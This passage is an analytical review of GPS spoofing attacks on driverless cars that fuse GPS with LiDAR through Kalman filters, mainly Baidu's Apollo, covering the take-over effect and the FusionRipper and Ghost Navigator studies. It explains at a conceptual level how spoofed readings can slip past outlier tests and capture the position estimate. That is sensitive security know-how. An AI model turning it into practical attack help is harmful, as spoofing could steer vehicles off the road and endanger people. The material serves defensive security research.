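To find out how typical Apollo is, Shen and colleagues surveyed papers on fusion-based localization from three leading robotics conferences in 2018 and 2019. Of the 18 papers, 14 used some form of Kalman filter: seven a linear one, four an extended one and three an unscented one. The extended and unscented versions handle motion that does not follow linear equations. Of the other four papers, two used graph optimization, one used a neural network, and one used a particle filter, which tracks many possible positions at once.

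The survey covers published research, so it is only a loose guide to what companies put in cars. Judging by their titles, several of the 18 papers are about humanoid robots, drones or underwater vehicles. Shen and colleagues add that Udacity's and Coursera's self-driving courses taught Kalman-based fusion, so many engineers entering the industry would have learned it.

More recent work suggests that the design has lasted. Zhang and colleagues report that Apollo kept its fusion module from version 2.0 to 10.0, and they tested Shenlan, an open-source system that also uses an error-state Kalman filter. Berkane describes a close relative, the multiplicative extended Kalman filter, as still widely used in inertial navigation. Newer "invariant" filters use the geometry of rotation and motion to keep their error equations accurate when the estimate is far off, but they do not check whether a satellite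 signal is genuine.

The main alternative to a Kalman filter is a factor graph, which keeps a series of states and the measurements that connect them, whereas a Kalman filter keeps only its latest estimate and covariance. An optimizer finds the path that best fits all the measurements, so a new measurement can change the estimate of where the car was a few seconds ago. *GNSS/Multi-Sensor Fusion Using Continuous-Time Factor Graph Optimization for Robust Localization* (Barfoot, 2023) reports that such a system kept working in dense city streets where a classic fusion method failed because its sensors had degraded. On a 17-kilometre route through Aachen in Germany, the factor-graph system's average horizontal error was 0.48 metres.

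That error is impressively small for such difficult conditions, but it is much larger than the 0.29 metres that Reid and colleagues allow on local streets. The comparison with Apollo is also uneven because the Aachen system used LiDAR to track its movement from scan to scan, while Apollo matches scans to a surveyed map. A factor graph might expose a false GPS reading by comparing it with measurements from before and after. However, it too normally weights measurements by their stated uncertainty, and coping with degraded sensors does not show that it can resist deliberately false signals. Shen and colleagues left open whether the less common fusion designs are more secure.

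### The case for fusion as a defence

In 2020, Shen and colleagues described a general belief that sensor fusion could defeat GPS spoofing in practice. The six works they cited, published between 2012 and 2018, were a review of anti-spoofing techniques and papers on road navigation, ships, drones and autonomous vehicles. Only one has autonomous vehicles in its title, so much of the support came from other kinds of navigation. Wan and colleagues made a related claim about Apollo, that good uncertainty estimates protect the system when a sensor fails. Their evidence came from outdated maps and blocked satellite signals, and they did not test false satellite signals.

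One reason sensor fusion was expected to resist spoofing is that its sources are independent. A false radio signal cannot change the distance a laser measures to a wall or the rotation a gyroscope measures in a bend. An attacker would have to deceive several physical systems at once to make every source indicate the same wrong position.

In Apollo, however, the sources are not fully independent, because they exchange information through the filter. The LiDAR locator starts its search at the position the filter predicts, and the GPS software uses the same prediction to help count wavelengths. The filter also uses GPS and LiDAR positions to estimate the IMU's errors, so a false position can affect later predictions. Wan and colleagues note that searching a wider area can improve the LiDAR locator's chances of recovering after the filter drifts in an abnormal event, but it takes more computing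 power.

LiDAR corrections are also frequent. Suppose a single false GPS reading has shifted the estimate by 7 centimetres, the maximum in the low-uncertainty example. If each correct LiDAR position passes the outlier test and has a gain of 0.5, it halves the remaining error. The release that Shen and colleagues studied uses five LiDAR positions for each GPS position, so the error falls to about 2 millimetres by the time the next GPS reading arrives. The system in Baidu's earlier paper uses only two, which would leave almost 2 centimetres. With a gain of 0.2, even five corrections would leave a third of the original error. The protection therefore depends on how often LiDAR positions arrive and how much weight they receive. Zhang and colleagues, who studied how to defeat this kind of fusion, agree that frequent and accurate LiDAR positions can mitigate the deception.

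Outlier rejection guards against large jumps in the GPS position. A position 10 metres from the prediction has a test value of 20,000 in the low-uncertainty example and about 2,350 in the high-uncertainty one, both more than 600 times the threshold. A spoofer who transmits a distant position would therefore achieve little against a filter with a working test, though the same transmission could mislead a device that relies on GPS alone.

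The test stops large errors, and small errors that pass it receive only partial weight before LiDAR pulls the estimate back. An attacker therefore seems unable to introduce an error that is both large enough to matter and small enough to pass the test. This argument is sound, and experiments by Shen and colleagues later confirmed that fusion limits the effect of GPS spoofing much of the time.

### What the case assumes

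The filter's equations treat errors as random noise, not deliberate interference. Wan and colleagues model each GPS position as the true value plus noise with a mean of zero, so errors to the left and right cancel out over time. The formula for the Kalman gain, K, relies on this assumption. If a spoofer adds a constant offset *b* to a GPS reading, the correction shifts the expected estimate by K*b, which the noise model doesn't represent.

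The filter's uncertainty gives no warning of it either. For a single number, the updated variance is

P̂ = (1 − K) P

and the measurement itself, z, does not appear in the formula. In the low-uncertainty example, a GPS reading that is off by 10 centimetres passes the test and moves the estimate by 5 centimetres if the prediction was exact. The filter's standard deviation meanwhile falls from 5 centimetres to 3.5, just as it would after a perfect reading. The estimate has become worse and its stated uncertainty has improved.

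The case also assumes that the stated uncertainties are accurate. R sets the weight of a measurement and, together with P, the width of the outlier test. If a wrong GPS position arrives with a small R, the filter gives it the weight of a precise one. P can also be wrong, even without an attacker. Berkane notes that conventional extended Kalman filters rely on approximations that hold only for small errors, and that large initial errors or long periods of weak outside correction can make them inconsistent. An inconsistent filter's real errors no longer match its stated uncertainty, so its weights and outlier test are wrong.

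Finally, fusion works best when no one is deliberately making a sensor fail. LiDAR and GPS tend to have trouble in different places, so their ordinary failures rarely coincide. If each is unreliable 1% of the time, independently of the other, both are unreliable together 0.01% of the time. But if someone transmits false GPS signals throughout a drive, GPS is always wrong, and both fail together whenever LiDAR is unreliable, which is 1% of the time, or a hundred times as often. Shen and colleagues found that in some of the periods when LiDAR is unreliable, the system can enter a take-over effect, in which spoofed GPS dominates the estimate and the outlier test rejects correct LiDAR positions.

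## Why can one false source still capture the fused position?

The outlier test compares each measurement with the filter's own prediction, so it protects the car only while that prediction is roughly right. In the take-over effect, false GPS has moved the estimate so far that accurate LiDAR positions fail the test, and the filter rejects the one source that could correct the estimate. Shen and colleagues discovered the effect while measuring how far false GPS could move Apollo's position estimate in the worst case.

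### The worst case in Apollo

The researchers had only Apollo's compiled program, so they searched for the worst case by experiment. They ran the program many times on the same sensor data, changing only the GPS positions, to find the false positions that displaced the output furthest. Each test covered ten GPS readings, or ten seconds. The false readings had the stated uncertainty typical of genuine ones, so the software had no basis for giving them less weight.

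They first used synthetic data for a car driving straight ahead at a constant 72 kilometres an hour, with every LiDAR position exactly right. No window produced a deviation of more than 0.076 metres, about a quarter of the distance to the lane line on a narrow local road. The outlier test limited the effect of the first false reading to about 6 centimetres, and five correct LiDAR positions then removed most of that before the next GPS reading arrived, so each new false reading had almost no earlier deviation to build on.

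The second data set was a real four-minute drive in Sunnyvale, California, where 90% of the windows allowed a larger deviation than the synthetic maximum. The deviation stayed below half a metre in 71% of the windows and below 0.895 metres in 76%. At 0.895 metres, the car passes the outer edge of the shoulder on a narrow local road. In 14% of the windows, the deviation exceeded two metres, enough to take the car off the highway as well.

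Fusion therefore protected against spoofing most of the time. *SoK* (2025), a review of sensor attacks on autonomous vehicles, also concludes that fusion reduces the impact of GPS spoofing. It adds that spoofing outside the laboratory is often accurate only to within metres. Shen and colleagues assumed an attacker could control the false position precisely, so they tested the software under harsher conditions than it would usually face.

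The percentages need careful interpretation, though, because a deviation below 0.895 metres can still take the car across the lane line. The search also maximized the deviation one reading at a time, so it was a demanding test, but its results are not a mathematical upper limit.

The 14% also doesn't estimate how often driverless cars are vulnerable, because it comes from a single 257-second drive. That drive has room for only 25 separate ten-second windows, too few to produce the published percentages. The windows must therefore have overlapped, and one bad stretch of road could account for many of them.

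### How correct positions become outliers

The take-over effect begins when the filter's estimated uncertainty is high, for instance because the LiDAR locator's recent positions have been uncertain. GPS readings then shift its position estimate more, as in the earlier textbook example, where a reading that was 30 centimetres off moved the estimate by 28 centimetres.

That correction also lowers the filter's variance from 0.04 to about 0.0024 m², which brings the standard deviation down from 20 centimetres to about 5. Now suppose that a LiDAR position arrives immediately afterwards. It is exactly right and has a stated standard deviation of 5 centimetres, but it is 28 centimetres from the estimate. Its test value is

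χ² = 0.28² / (0.0024 + 0.0025) ≈ 16

This is more than four times the usual threshold of 3.841, so the software discards the correct position.

A more precise LiDAR position would do even worse on the test. With a stated standard deviation of 1 centimetre, the same correct position would have a test value of about 31, because a smaller stated uncertainty makes the gap harder to explain as noise.

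In Apollo the process was more gradual. At first the LiDAR positions still passed the test, but their high stated uncertainty gave them little weight, so they removed only part of the error. The next GPS reading added to what remained. Eventually the LiDAR positions were too far from the estimate to pass the test. Shen and colleagues confirmed this from their logged test values, which showed LiDAR positions becoming outliers in the later parts of the windows with large deviations.

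Once this happens, the error tends to sustain itself. A rejected LiDAR position neither corrects the estimate nor reduces the filter's uncertainty, so the uncertainty and the weight of GPS both stay higher than they would if the filter accepted LiDAR. The filter also uses IMU data to predict the next position from the wrong one. False GPS readings close to that prediction look normal, and correct LiDAR positions look faulty.

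In every window with a deviation of more than two metres, the error grew exponentially. When the researchers removed the LiDAR positions from the synthetic data and repeated the analysis, the error grew in a very similar way. So during a take-over, a system with working LiDAR behaved much as if GPS were its only outside source of position.

A filter can also reject correct measurements without any attack. *Kalman Filtering with Uncertain and Asynchronous Measurement Epochs* describes how this can happen when accurate measurements from a fast-moving vehicle arrive late and the software doesn't allow for the delay.

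Spacecraft engineers have long prepared for such failures. Carpenter and D'Souza (2025), in *Navigation Filter Best Practices*, a NASA handbook, stress that the covariance matrix must represent the real errors accurately. They also recommend several ways to recover:

- Operators should be able to choose which types of measurement the filter processes, and to override its outlier test.
- They should be able to reset the covariance without changing the position estimate.
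- The spacecraft should keep a backup trajectory that no measurement has altered since the start, so that the filter can restart from it.

These measures are harder to apply in a driverless car. An override helps only if a person or other software can identify the wrong source, and a Level 4 car cannot count on a person to do so within seconds. Resetting the covariance to a larger value would let the LiDAR positions pass the test again, but it would also give false GPS more weight. A backup based on the IMU alone would soon drift too far to keep the car in its lane.

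### What made some stretches vulnerable

The false GPS readings alone could not explain why take-over occurred in some windows and not in others. Shen and colleagues analyzed the filter's equations and found four other factors that could affect the deviation: the filter's initial uncertainty, the LiDAR locator's reported uncertainty, the gap between the LiDAR position and the filter's estimate before spoofing, and the motion measured by the IMU.

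They then varied each factor in the synthetic data. Higher filter uncertainty led to larger deviations. So did higher LiDAR uncertainty, until further increases made little difference. The effect of the gap was less regular. With a small gap, LiDAR corrected the error. With a larger gap, the filter overcorrected because the LiDAR positions also changed its velocity estimate, and the position swung to the opposite side. When the gap was larger still, the LiDAR positions failed the outlier test and the deviation grew again. Higher acceleration measured by the IMU also generally led to larger deviations.

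All four factors could therefore matter. The researchers compared the windows with a take-over effect to those without one to see which factors mattered in the real drive.

| Factor | Correlation with take-over | Odds ratio |
|---|---|---|
| Filter uncertainty at the start | 0.42 | 21.1 |
| LiDAR's stated uncertainty | 0.44 | 11.8 |
| Gap between LiDAR and the estimate | 0.12 | 5.9 |
| Motion measured by the IMU | 0.01 | 1.95 |

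The odds of take-over are the number of windows with a take-over divided by the number without one. An odds ratio of 21 means these odds were 21 times as high when the filter's uncertainty was high as when it was low. The ratio of probabilities is close to 21 only if take-over is rare. Only filter uncertainty and LiDAR uncertainty were statistically significant in both tests. The gap was significant in the odds-ratio test but not in the correlation test, and the IMU was significant in neither.

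These results look more certain than they are, because neighbouring windows overlap and share the same road and much of the same sensor data. The two main factors are also related. Uncertain LiDAR positions reduce the filter's uncertainty less, so a stretch with poor LiDAR tends to score high on both. The evidence for these two factors is still good, because changing them directly in synthetic tests had effects in the direction that the equations predict.

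Shen and colleagues trace the high uncertainty to sensor noise and inaccuracies in LiDAR matching, both of which occurred with the high-end equipment used in driverless cars. This explains why take-over never appeared in the noise-free data. The noise and matching errors occur without an attacker causing them, and manufacturers cannot eliminate them entirely.

The filter relies more on GPS when LiDAR is weak, which is useful if the GPS signals are genuine but dangerous if they are false. Giving GPS less weight during these stretches would leave the car dependent mainly on its IMU.

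### Does the car's motion matter?

The weak result for the IMU suggested that vulnerability depended little on how the car was moving. Zhang and colleagues disputed this in 2025. On recorded drives in which acceleration and rotation changed together, they observed take-over in 16.7% of cases and argue that changes in sensor noise and update rates were too small to explain it. The figure alone is weak evidence because they give no comparable rate for steady driving. Their better evidence comes from a simulation without sensor noise, in which they could change the motion and keep everything else the same.

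The simulation examined observability, which is how well a system's measurements determine a particular part of its state. For example, a parked car's heading is unobservable from GPS positions alone, because they all fall on the same spot whichever way the car faces. When the car drives forward, its successive positions form a line that shows its heading, even though the GPS is no more precise.

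Zhang and colleagues measured observability by combining the filter's motion and measurement equations over a whole run into one large matrix and calculating its singular values. These values show how strongly the measurements respond to changes in the state. If the singular value for part of the state is small, that part can be quite wrong while the measurements barely change.

Higher speed and stronger acceleration both made position less observable, while turning at a steady speed had little effect. The Kalman gain for GPS position also rose with acceleration, so a GPS reading with the same stated precision had more influence on the estimate.

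The filter's equations allow for this, because the car's acceleration and rotation enter the prediction step and so affect the covariance and the gain. The filter in the simulation also used a velocity measurement from GPS, expressed along the car's own axes. If the estimated heading is wrong by a small angle ε, a forward speed *v* appears to include a sideways speed of

v sin ε

A heading error of half a degree produces a velocity error of less than 1 centimetre per second when the car is moving at 1 metre per second, but 13 centimetres per second at 15 metres per second. The link between heading errors and velocity errors therefore strengthens with speed.

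When Zhang and colleagues removed this velocity measurement from the filter, the same false GPS offset had the same effect at every acceleration they tested. The influence of motion therefore depends on which measurements a filter uses, so the simulated filter's results may not apply to another design.

In the simulation, a constant GPS offset moved the estimate by up to 31% more than expected, depending on the motion. Apollo's own software showed the same trend when tested on data from a real vehicle at five speeds between 0.5 and 4.5 metres per second, but the deviations differed by only about a tenth. By comparison, the worst deviation in the 2020 study rose from under 8 centimetres in noise-free data to more than two metres in the real drive. On this evidence, motion can make a vulnerable system worse, but low confidence in the filter and LiDAR remains the better-supported explanation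 for why take-over begins.

The simulation also differs from Apollo in an important way, because its GPS and LiDAR each supplied ten positions a second, whereas the Apollo release in the 2020 study received five LiDAR positions for every GPS position. The test vehicle had a top speed of 4.5 metres per second, about 16 kilometres an hour, so the findings for normal road speeds come from simulation. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that Chang and colleagues reached different conclusions in an earlier analysis, finding that sensor update rates were important and considering steady motion the more vulnerable state.

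The 2020 and 2025 findings conflict less than they first appear to. Shen and colleagues had already found that acceleration affected the deviation in synthetic data. They found no significant effect in one four-minute drive, but a drive that short may not have varied enough to reveal it. Zhang and colleagues are right that the earlier analysis understated the effect of motion, although their own results do not establish how much it matters in ordinary traffic.

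A localization system that resists false GPS at a steady speed could therefore behave differently when the car brakes, accelerates or turns. Manufacturers would need to measure the worst error over the full range of motion that the car's operational design domain allows, including on stretches of road where LiDAR is weak.

### Random faults and deliberate errors

An attacker can adapt to a Kalman filter, unlike the random faults that these filters have an excellent record of handling. According to Carpenter and D'Souza, NASA has used extended Kalman filters on well over a hundred Space Shuttle missions and many other flights, and has never attributed a failure to one.

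If ten successive GPS errors are independent and equally likely to fall to the left or the right, the chance that all ten fall on the same side is 1 in 512. A spoofer can put every error on the same side, and each reading may still pass the outlier test, because the test checks only whether noise could explain that reading.

Control theorists studied this problem before anyone applied it to driverless cars. *False data injection attacks in control systems* (Mo and Sinopoli, 2010) analysed a system with a Kalman filter, an automatic controller and a failure detector. In its model, the attacker controls some of the sensors and tries to destabilize the system. Abnormal readings would usually trigger an alarm, so the attacker has to choose false data that the detector accepts.

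Miao, Zhu and colleagues explain in *Coding Schemes for Securing Cyber-Physical Systems Against Stealthy Data Injection Attacks* that such an attack must increase the error in the estimate while keeping the residual, the difference between each measurement and its prediction, small. A statistical detector that examines only the residuals then misses the attack. An attacker who knows enough about the system can design false data that does both.

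Miao and colleagues propose transforming the sensor outputs with a coding matrix, which makes the residuals larger when someone injects false data. This could protect measurements on their way from a sensor to the filter. It would do much less against GPS spoofing, because the attacker fakes the radio signal from which the receiver computes its position, and the software would then encode the false position in the same way as a true one.

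*Integrity Attacks on Cyber-Physical Systems* suggests a different way to assess such systems by calculating the set of all states and estimation errors that an attacker could cause without triggering the failure detector. For a car, engineers could compare the largest sideways error in that set with the space available in the lane. In their worst-case search, Shen and colleagues tried to find that error experimentally for one system and a few minutes of data.

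Earlier theoretical studies of attacks on Kalman filters did not settle whether sensor fusion would help because, as Shen and colleagues point out, they considered a single source of measurements and gave the attacker full access to the filter's internal values. Shen's team showed that take-over could occur even when a correct, independent source was present throughout. *Development of Vision-Language Model-based GNSS Spoofing Detection for Autonomous Vehicle Navigation* (2026) concludes from this study and one by Zhang and colleagues that checking whether a system's numbers agree with one another may not be enough to establish that its satellite positions are genuine.

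Still, a fused system contains evidence that a single-source system lacks. During a take-over, the GPS residuals may be small while the LiDAR residuals are large, and the filter rejects one LiDAR position after another. If the stated uncertainties are right and the errors are independent, the usual test rejects a genuine position 5% of the time. Five rejections in a row would happen by chance about once in 3.2 million sets of five. An outlier test that treats every reading separately ignores this pattern. However, the pattern does not identify the faulty source, because an outdated map could also produce a long run of rejected LiDAR positions while GPS was correct.

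## How strong is the evidence that this works against real vehicles?

GPS spoofing can push a driverless car off the road only if the car's receiver accepts the false signals, the fusion software follows the false position, and the controller steers by the result. Researchers have tested the last two steps on recorded drives, in simulation and on one slow vehicle, which hit a curb. But neither of the two main studies tested the first step. Both teams assumed the receiver would accept false signals, and inserted false GPS positions directly into the software instead of transmitting signals at a moving driverless car.

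In 2020, Shen and colleagues studied an attack they called FusionRipper. Zhang and colleagues followed in 2025 with *The Ghost Navigator*. Both attacks aim to trigger the take-over effect. On local roads, both teams used a success threshold of 0.895 metres for the off-road goal (past the shoulder) and 2.405 metres for the wrong-way goal (fully in the next lane).

### FusionRipper on recorded drives

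Shen's team ran Apollo's fusion software on six recorded drives. One was Baidu's four-minute drive in Sunnyvale, and the other five came from a public dataset called KAIST Complex Urban, with three on local roads and two on highways. The researchers started an attack at every GPS reading and measured how often the attacks reached their goal. When attacks could last two minutes, at least 97% on each drive achieved the off-road goal and at least 91.3% achieved the wrong-way goal. Successful attacks took less than 30 seconds on average. When attacks were limited to 30 seconds, the average success rate was still above 75%.

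For these figures, Shen and colleagues tried 180 combinations of settings on each drive and reported the best result. The best combination was different for each of the six drives, and an attacker could not know it in advance, so the 97% success rate doesn't show how often a spoofer on the road would succeed. The team therefore ran a fairer test on the KAIST drives, choosing the settings on four drives and trying them on the fifth. Averaged over all five possible splits, the attack succeeded 84.2% of the time for the off-road goal and 80.7% for the wrong-way goal. These are better estimates of what an attacker who prepared in advance might achieve, although the same vehicle recorded all five drives.

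The attempts also overlap heavily, so the sample is smaller than it looks. The Sunnyvale drive has room for only two full two-minute attempts that don't overlap. Each KAIST drive also has room for only two, because the researchers used no more than its first five minutes. The six drives together therefore contain about twelve separate two-minute stretches. Most successes came well before the two minutes were up, so the evidence is somewhat broader than twelve trials, but the sample is still small.

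The KAIST drives also lacked the HD map that Apollo's LiDAR locator needs, so the researchers substituted an ideal locator that always gave the true position and a typical uncertainty. They argue that this made the attack harder, since LiDAR errors and uncertainty are among the main causes of take-over. They also picked the three local drives on which the filter was most confident, out of 18 compatible with Apollo.

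This argument is reasonable as far as LiDAR is concerned, because a real locator would sometimes do worse. But it doesn't explain why the attack nearly always succeeded on the KAIST drives. In the team's synthetic test, which also had perfect LiDAR positions, no ten-second attack moved the estimate by more than 7.6 centimetres. The KAIST attacks were longer, which may account for some of the difference, but something else in the recordings probably made the filter vulnerable. It could have been ordinary noise in the GPS and IMU data, which any car would have, or a poor match between Baidu's software and another team's car. The filter's average variance on the 18 local drives ranged from 0.0032 to more than 33, so the software evidently worked much better on some recordings than on others. If a poor match was the cause, the KAIST results are weaker evidence about cars that Baidu itself has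 set up.

The Sunnyvale drive doesn't have this problem, because it came with the map and all the sensor data that Apollo needs. The attack's best settings on that drive succeeded from 98% of starting points for the off-road goal and 97% for the wrong-way goal. Random false positions succeeded only 3.7% and 0.2% of the time. So fusion protected Apollo against crude spoofing, and the high success rates required an attack designed to exploit the filter's weakness.

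The team also tested FusionRipper on two other filters, both designed for general robotics, and it succeeded every time. However, spoofing random positions also achieved the off-road goal more than 95% of the time, and the filters' positions were off by more than a metre even without an attack. Filters that inaccurate could not keep a car in its lane, so the study's evidence about production systems comes from Apollo alone.

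### What happens when the car responds

The LiDAR and IMU data in a recorded drive stay the same during a simulated attack. In a real attack, the car would steer in response to the false position, and its movement would change what those sensors measure. These changes might help the filter recover.

Shen and colleagues first tested this by running Apollo's controller on the Sunnyvale recording. They calculated how each steering command would have moved the car and adjusted the LiDAR positions and IMU data to match. The success rates fell only slightly, to 97.0% for the off-road goal and 93.9% for the wrong-way goal. The calculation left out tyre friction and changes in the raw laser scans, and they switched off the perception module.

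The team then ran the complete Apollo system in a driving simulator, with perception, prediction and planning all working. In two scenarios, one pushing the car to the left and the other to the right, the car hit a road barrier or a stop sign. Simulated sensor data is unrealistically clean, so the team added random noise to the laser points. The runs show that the rest of Apollo may not prevent a crash, but the paper gives no success rate for them, so they don't show how often it would fail to.

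Testing the complete system matters because small design features can stop an attack. *SoK* gives an example from a different part of Apollo, which smooths the tracks of other vehicles before predicting where they will go. This smoothing can defeat an attack that works on the prediction algorithm alone. *SoK* also found that, of 59 attacks on object detection or localization, researchers had tested only 4 against sensor fusion. By that standard, the evidence for FusionRipper is unusually thorough.

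### Ghost Navigator

Zhang and colleagues designed their attack around the car's motion and tested it on Apollo, on Shenlan and on their own simulated filter. Success rates were 85% to 100% on Apollo and 100% on the other two. But the researchers first ran trials to find the starting point that worked best, then repeated the attack there 100 times. The results show that an attack that works at a certain point will usually work there again, but not how much of a drive is vulnerable.

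The comparison with FusionRipper is more informative because the starting points varied. The comparison used a Baidu recording that appears to be of the same Sunnyvale drive. Ghost Navigator did much better than FusionRipper, whose success rates in this test were far below those in the original FusionRipper study.

| Test on Baidu's recorded drive | Off-road | Wrong-way |
|---|---|---|
| FusionRipper in 2020, no added error | 98.0% | 97.0% |
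| FusionRipper in 2020, triple error | 84.3% | 74.2% |
| FusionRipper in 2025, triple error | 59.5% | 45.5% |
| Ghost Navigator in 2025, triple error | 82.0% | 73.5% |

The error in the table is a random inaccuracy that Shen and colleagues added to each false position. They estimated that a well-equipped attacker would have a typical error of about 6 centimetres, and they also tested double and triple that amount. With the 6-centimetre error, the success rates fell by less than one percentage point. With triple that error, the rates fell to 84.3% and 74.2%.

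Zhang and colleagues used triple error throughout their comparison, which explains part of FusionRipper's poor results. It doesn't explain all of them, because the 2020 test with triple error still produced much higher rates. The other differences lie in how the 2025 team ran the test. They started their own attack only within six selected stretches of the drive, but started FusionRipper at random points along the whole drive. Their error model also included a delay for the attacker's reactions, which the 2020 model did not. Their paper gives two different settings as the best ones for FusionRipper, so they may not have tested it with its best settings.

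Ghost Navigator's results are almost the same as those FusionRipper itself reported in 2020 with triple error. The comparison is therefore weak evidence that the newer attack is better, but it does show that Ghost Navigator was more consistent under these conditions. Its successful off-road attacks took 16.6 seconds on average, with a standard deviation of 3.6 seconds, while FusionRipper's averaged 20.2 seconds, with a standard deviation of 12.3 seconds. Starting only in selected stretches may also have contributed to Ghost Navigator's consistency.

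The 2025 test is more valuable as a check on the original finding. A different team ran FusionRipper against Apollo's software and found that it still worked about half the time, even with large errors. This makes it less likely that the 2020 results came from a mistake in the experiments. But both teams studied the same company's filter, apparently on the same few minutes of road, so their agreement doesn't show that the result holds more widely.

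### The vehicle that hit the curb

Zhang and colleagues also tested a physical vehicle, a small test platform running Apollo 6.0, on a road at their research institute that was not yet open to the public. They inserted false GPS positions into its software while it drove straight, turned and started from rest, and the vehicle struck the curb.

This is the most realistic test of how a car responds to a false position. The vehicle had real tyres and a real laser scanner, and its sensor data changed with its actual movement. The earlier experiments could only approximate these effects. The crash makes it much harder to argue that the car's movement would always bring the estimate back to the true position.

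However, the paper doesn't report how many times the team ran the test or how often the attack failed. The speeds were also low, at 1 to 4 metres per second (about 4 to 14 kilometres an hour), which was close to the platform's limit. Speed matters partly because a faster car covers more road during an attack. In 20 seconds, a car travels 80 metres at 4 metres per second, but almost 280 metres at 50 kilometres an hour. Over the longer distance, the LiDAR locator is more likely to pass both distinctive surroundings that help it correct the error and featureless ones that make its position estimate less certain.

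Researchers have tested the fusion software on data from the two highway drives in the 2020 study, but they have not published a test of a physical car at highway speeds.

### The missing radio test

Both teams had good reasons not to transmit false signals. Shen and colleagues cite the cost and the legal restrictions on GPS spoofing. Zhang and colleagues also cite the law, and wanted to avoid interfering with genuine satellite signals nearby.

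But inserting false data removes many ways an attack could fail. Every false position reaches the filter on time, close to where the attacker intended, with the stated uncertainty of a normal reading. On a real road, the receiver might keep tracking the genuine signals, switch between genuine and false ones, report a poor-quality position or raise a warning. Neither study tested a receiver's own defences.

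In reply, Shen and colleagues point out that other researchers have spoofed phones, drones, yachts and Tesla cars. Those demonstrations are good evidence that an attacker can deceive a receiver, including one in a car, but weaker evidence that the attacker can do it precisely enough to exploit Apollo's filter.

The precision of spoofing may be the biggest uncertainty. *SoK* attributes the metre-level accuracy of real spoofing to noise in the surroundings and incomplete knowledge of the target's hardware. Even when tripled, the spoofing error in the 2020 study was only about 17 centimetres. At that level, FusionRipper already failed on about one off-road attempt in six and one wrong-way attempt in four. Neither team tested errors of a metre or more.

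The added errors were also random and independent from one reading to the next, so they tended to cancel out. A real attacker's errors could stay in the same direction for many seconds, or the false signal could drop out at a critical moment. *SoK* describes the need to spoof continuously as the main bottleneck for this type of attack.

More recent work comes closer to the missing test, but on a different target. *GNSS Spoofing Threat for V2X communications* (2026) describes a test bench that broadcasts false satellite signals to the unit a vehicle uses to communicate with other vehicles and roadside equipment. This unit has its own satellite receiver, so the test involves a real radio link but no filter that compares GPS with LiDAR. The paper also notes that CAPEC, a public catalogue of attack patterns, rates this type of spoofing as highly unlikely because of the knowledge and materials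 it requires, while warning that its consequences could be serious. This general rating doesn't measure how hard it would be to attack any particular car.

### How realistic is the attacker?

The best evidence on how hard sensor attacks are in practice comes from smaller vehicles. *A Systematic Study of Physical Sensor Attack Hardness* (Kim, Bandyopadhyay and colleagues, 2024) examined 12 known attacks on drones, ground rovers and robotic submarines. Developers of the vehicles' software had told the researchers that such attacks were not a real threat because redundant sensors and software filters would stop them.

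The researchers failed to reproduce six of the 12 attacks, which at first seemed to support the developers. In one outdoor test, they transmitted false GPS signals at a vehicle, but its estimated position didn't move. They found that this was because its receiver used several satellite systems, while the false signals imitated only GPS, and because its inertial sensors still measured its motion correctly. The attack worked after the researchers fitted a GPS-only receiver and changed the vehicle's software to give GPS more weight.

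When they identified the conditions each attack needed and adjusted the attacks accordingly, 11 of the 12 succeeded. They then checked how often those conditions occurred in logs from real users. For a satellite-spoofing attack intended to crash a vehicle running the popular ArduPilot software, this depended almost entirely on the attacker's abilities. The version that earlier researchers had demonstrated would have worked in none of the 101 ArduPilot logs. A worst-case attacker, able to imitate every satellite system at once, could have succeeded in 58% of them, but nobody had demonstrated that ability in a real-world experiment.

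These percentages don't apply to driverless cars, which have different sensors and software. But the finding matters for FusionRipper and Ghost Navigator, because both studies assume an attacker much closer to the worst case, who controls the position the receiver computes, whatever satellite systems it uses. Kim and colleagues show that this assumption can change how often an attack succeeds from never to more than half the time. They also show that a failed first attempt is poor evidence of safety, because a more careful attacker may succeed.

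The attacker must also know where the target is. *Development of Vision-Language Model-based GNSS Spoofing Detection for Autonomous Vehicle Navigation* notes that a spoofer often needs a vehicle's current location, intended route and destination. FusionRipper is more demanding, because the attacker must continuously measure the car's exact position from another vehicle. Shen and colleagues argue that driverless cars already track surrounding traffic precisely, so an attacker with similar sensors could do the same. That is plausible, but they list it as an assumption they have not tested on the road.

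In the experiments, the test program read the car's deviation directly from the output of the fusion software. A real attacker would have to estimate it from outside the car, through traffic and around bends, which is harder. The test with added error partly allows for this, but it doesn't include a blocked view or times when the attacker loses track of the car.

Zhang and colleagues say their method does not need a second vehicle to follow the target, which would remove a major practical obstacle. But they still assume an attacker who continuously monitors the target's speed and direction, and their experiments took this information from the target's own data. They have shown that an attack can work with less information about the car's position in its lane, but not how an attacker would obtain the speed and direction.

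### Other companies' cars

All of this evidence comes from systems that outsiders can obtain. Shen and colleagues say it is unclear whether cars from other leading companies, such as Waymo, are vulnerable, but they argue that any company using a similar Kalman filter would have the same design weakness. Those companies therefore have good reason to test their own systems, but Apollo's success rates can't be assumed to apply to them. Even among the three filters in the 2020 study, random spoofing almost always failed against one and almost always succeeded against another.

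The research literature on these attacks is also small. *Lateral-Direction Localization Attack in High-Level Autonomous Driving* (2023) describes FusionRipper as the only attack its authors knew of that could defeat fused localization in a highly automated car. Three years later, *Development of Vision-Language Model-based GNSS Spoofing Detection for Autonomous Vehicle Navigation* still used FusionRipper and Ghost Navigator as its examples of recent attacks on fusion. Companies may have run more realistic tests privately, on their own cars and with permission to transmit, but outsiders would find it hard to assess any unpublished results.

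## What makes this threat different from other GPS and sensor attacks?

False GPS signals have misled ships, drones and phones for years, and researchers have fooled the cameras and LiDAR of driverless cars in many ways. Spoofing a car that fuses GPS with LiDAR resembles these attacks, but differs in what has to fail before anyone gets hurt and in who could notice in time.

| Threat | What it deceives | What has to fail | Who or what could notice | Main harm |
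|---|---|---|---|---|
| False GPS to a navigation app | Route guidance | The driver's sense of the route | The driver | A wrong turn or destination |
| False GPS to a drone or ship that follows it directly | The only source of absolute position | The receiver | A crew or remote operator | A diverted vehicle |
| False coordinates from a cargo tracker | A dispatcher far away | The tracker or its data | The dispatcher or an escort | Theft |
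| Jamming | Nothing, because it only blocks GPS | The backup sources of position | The receiver | Lost accuracy or a stop |
| Attacks on object detection | The car's picture of its surroundings | Detection by several sensors over time | The other sensors | A collision or needless braking |
| False LiDAR returns aimed at localization | The LiDAR locator | Scan matching and any fusion behind it | GPS, cameras or speed sensors | A wrong position, often along the road |
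| False GPS to a car with fused localization | The fused position | The receiver and the fusion | Lane cameras, or the LiDAR locator if the filter still accepts it | Leaving the lane or the road |

### People and vehicles that follow GPS directly

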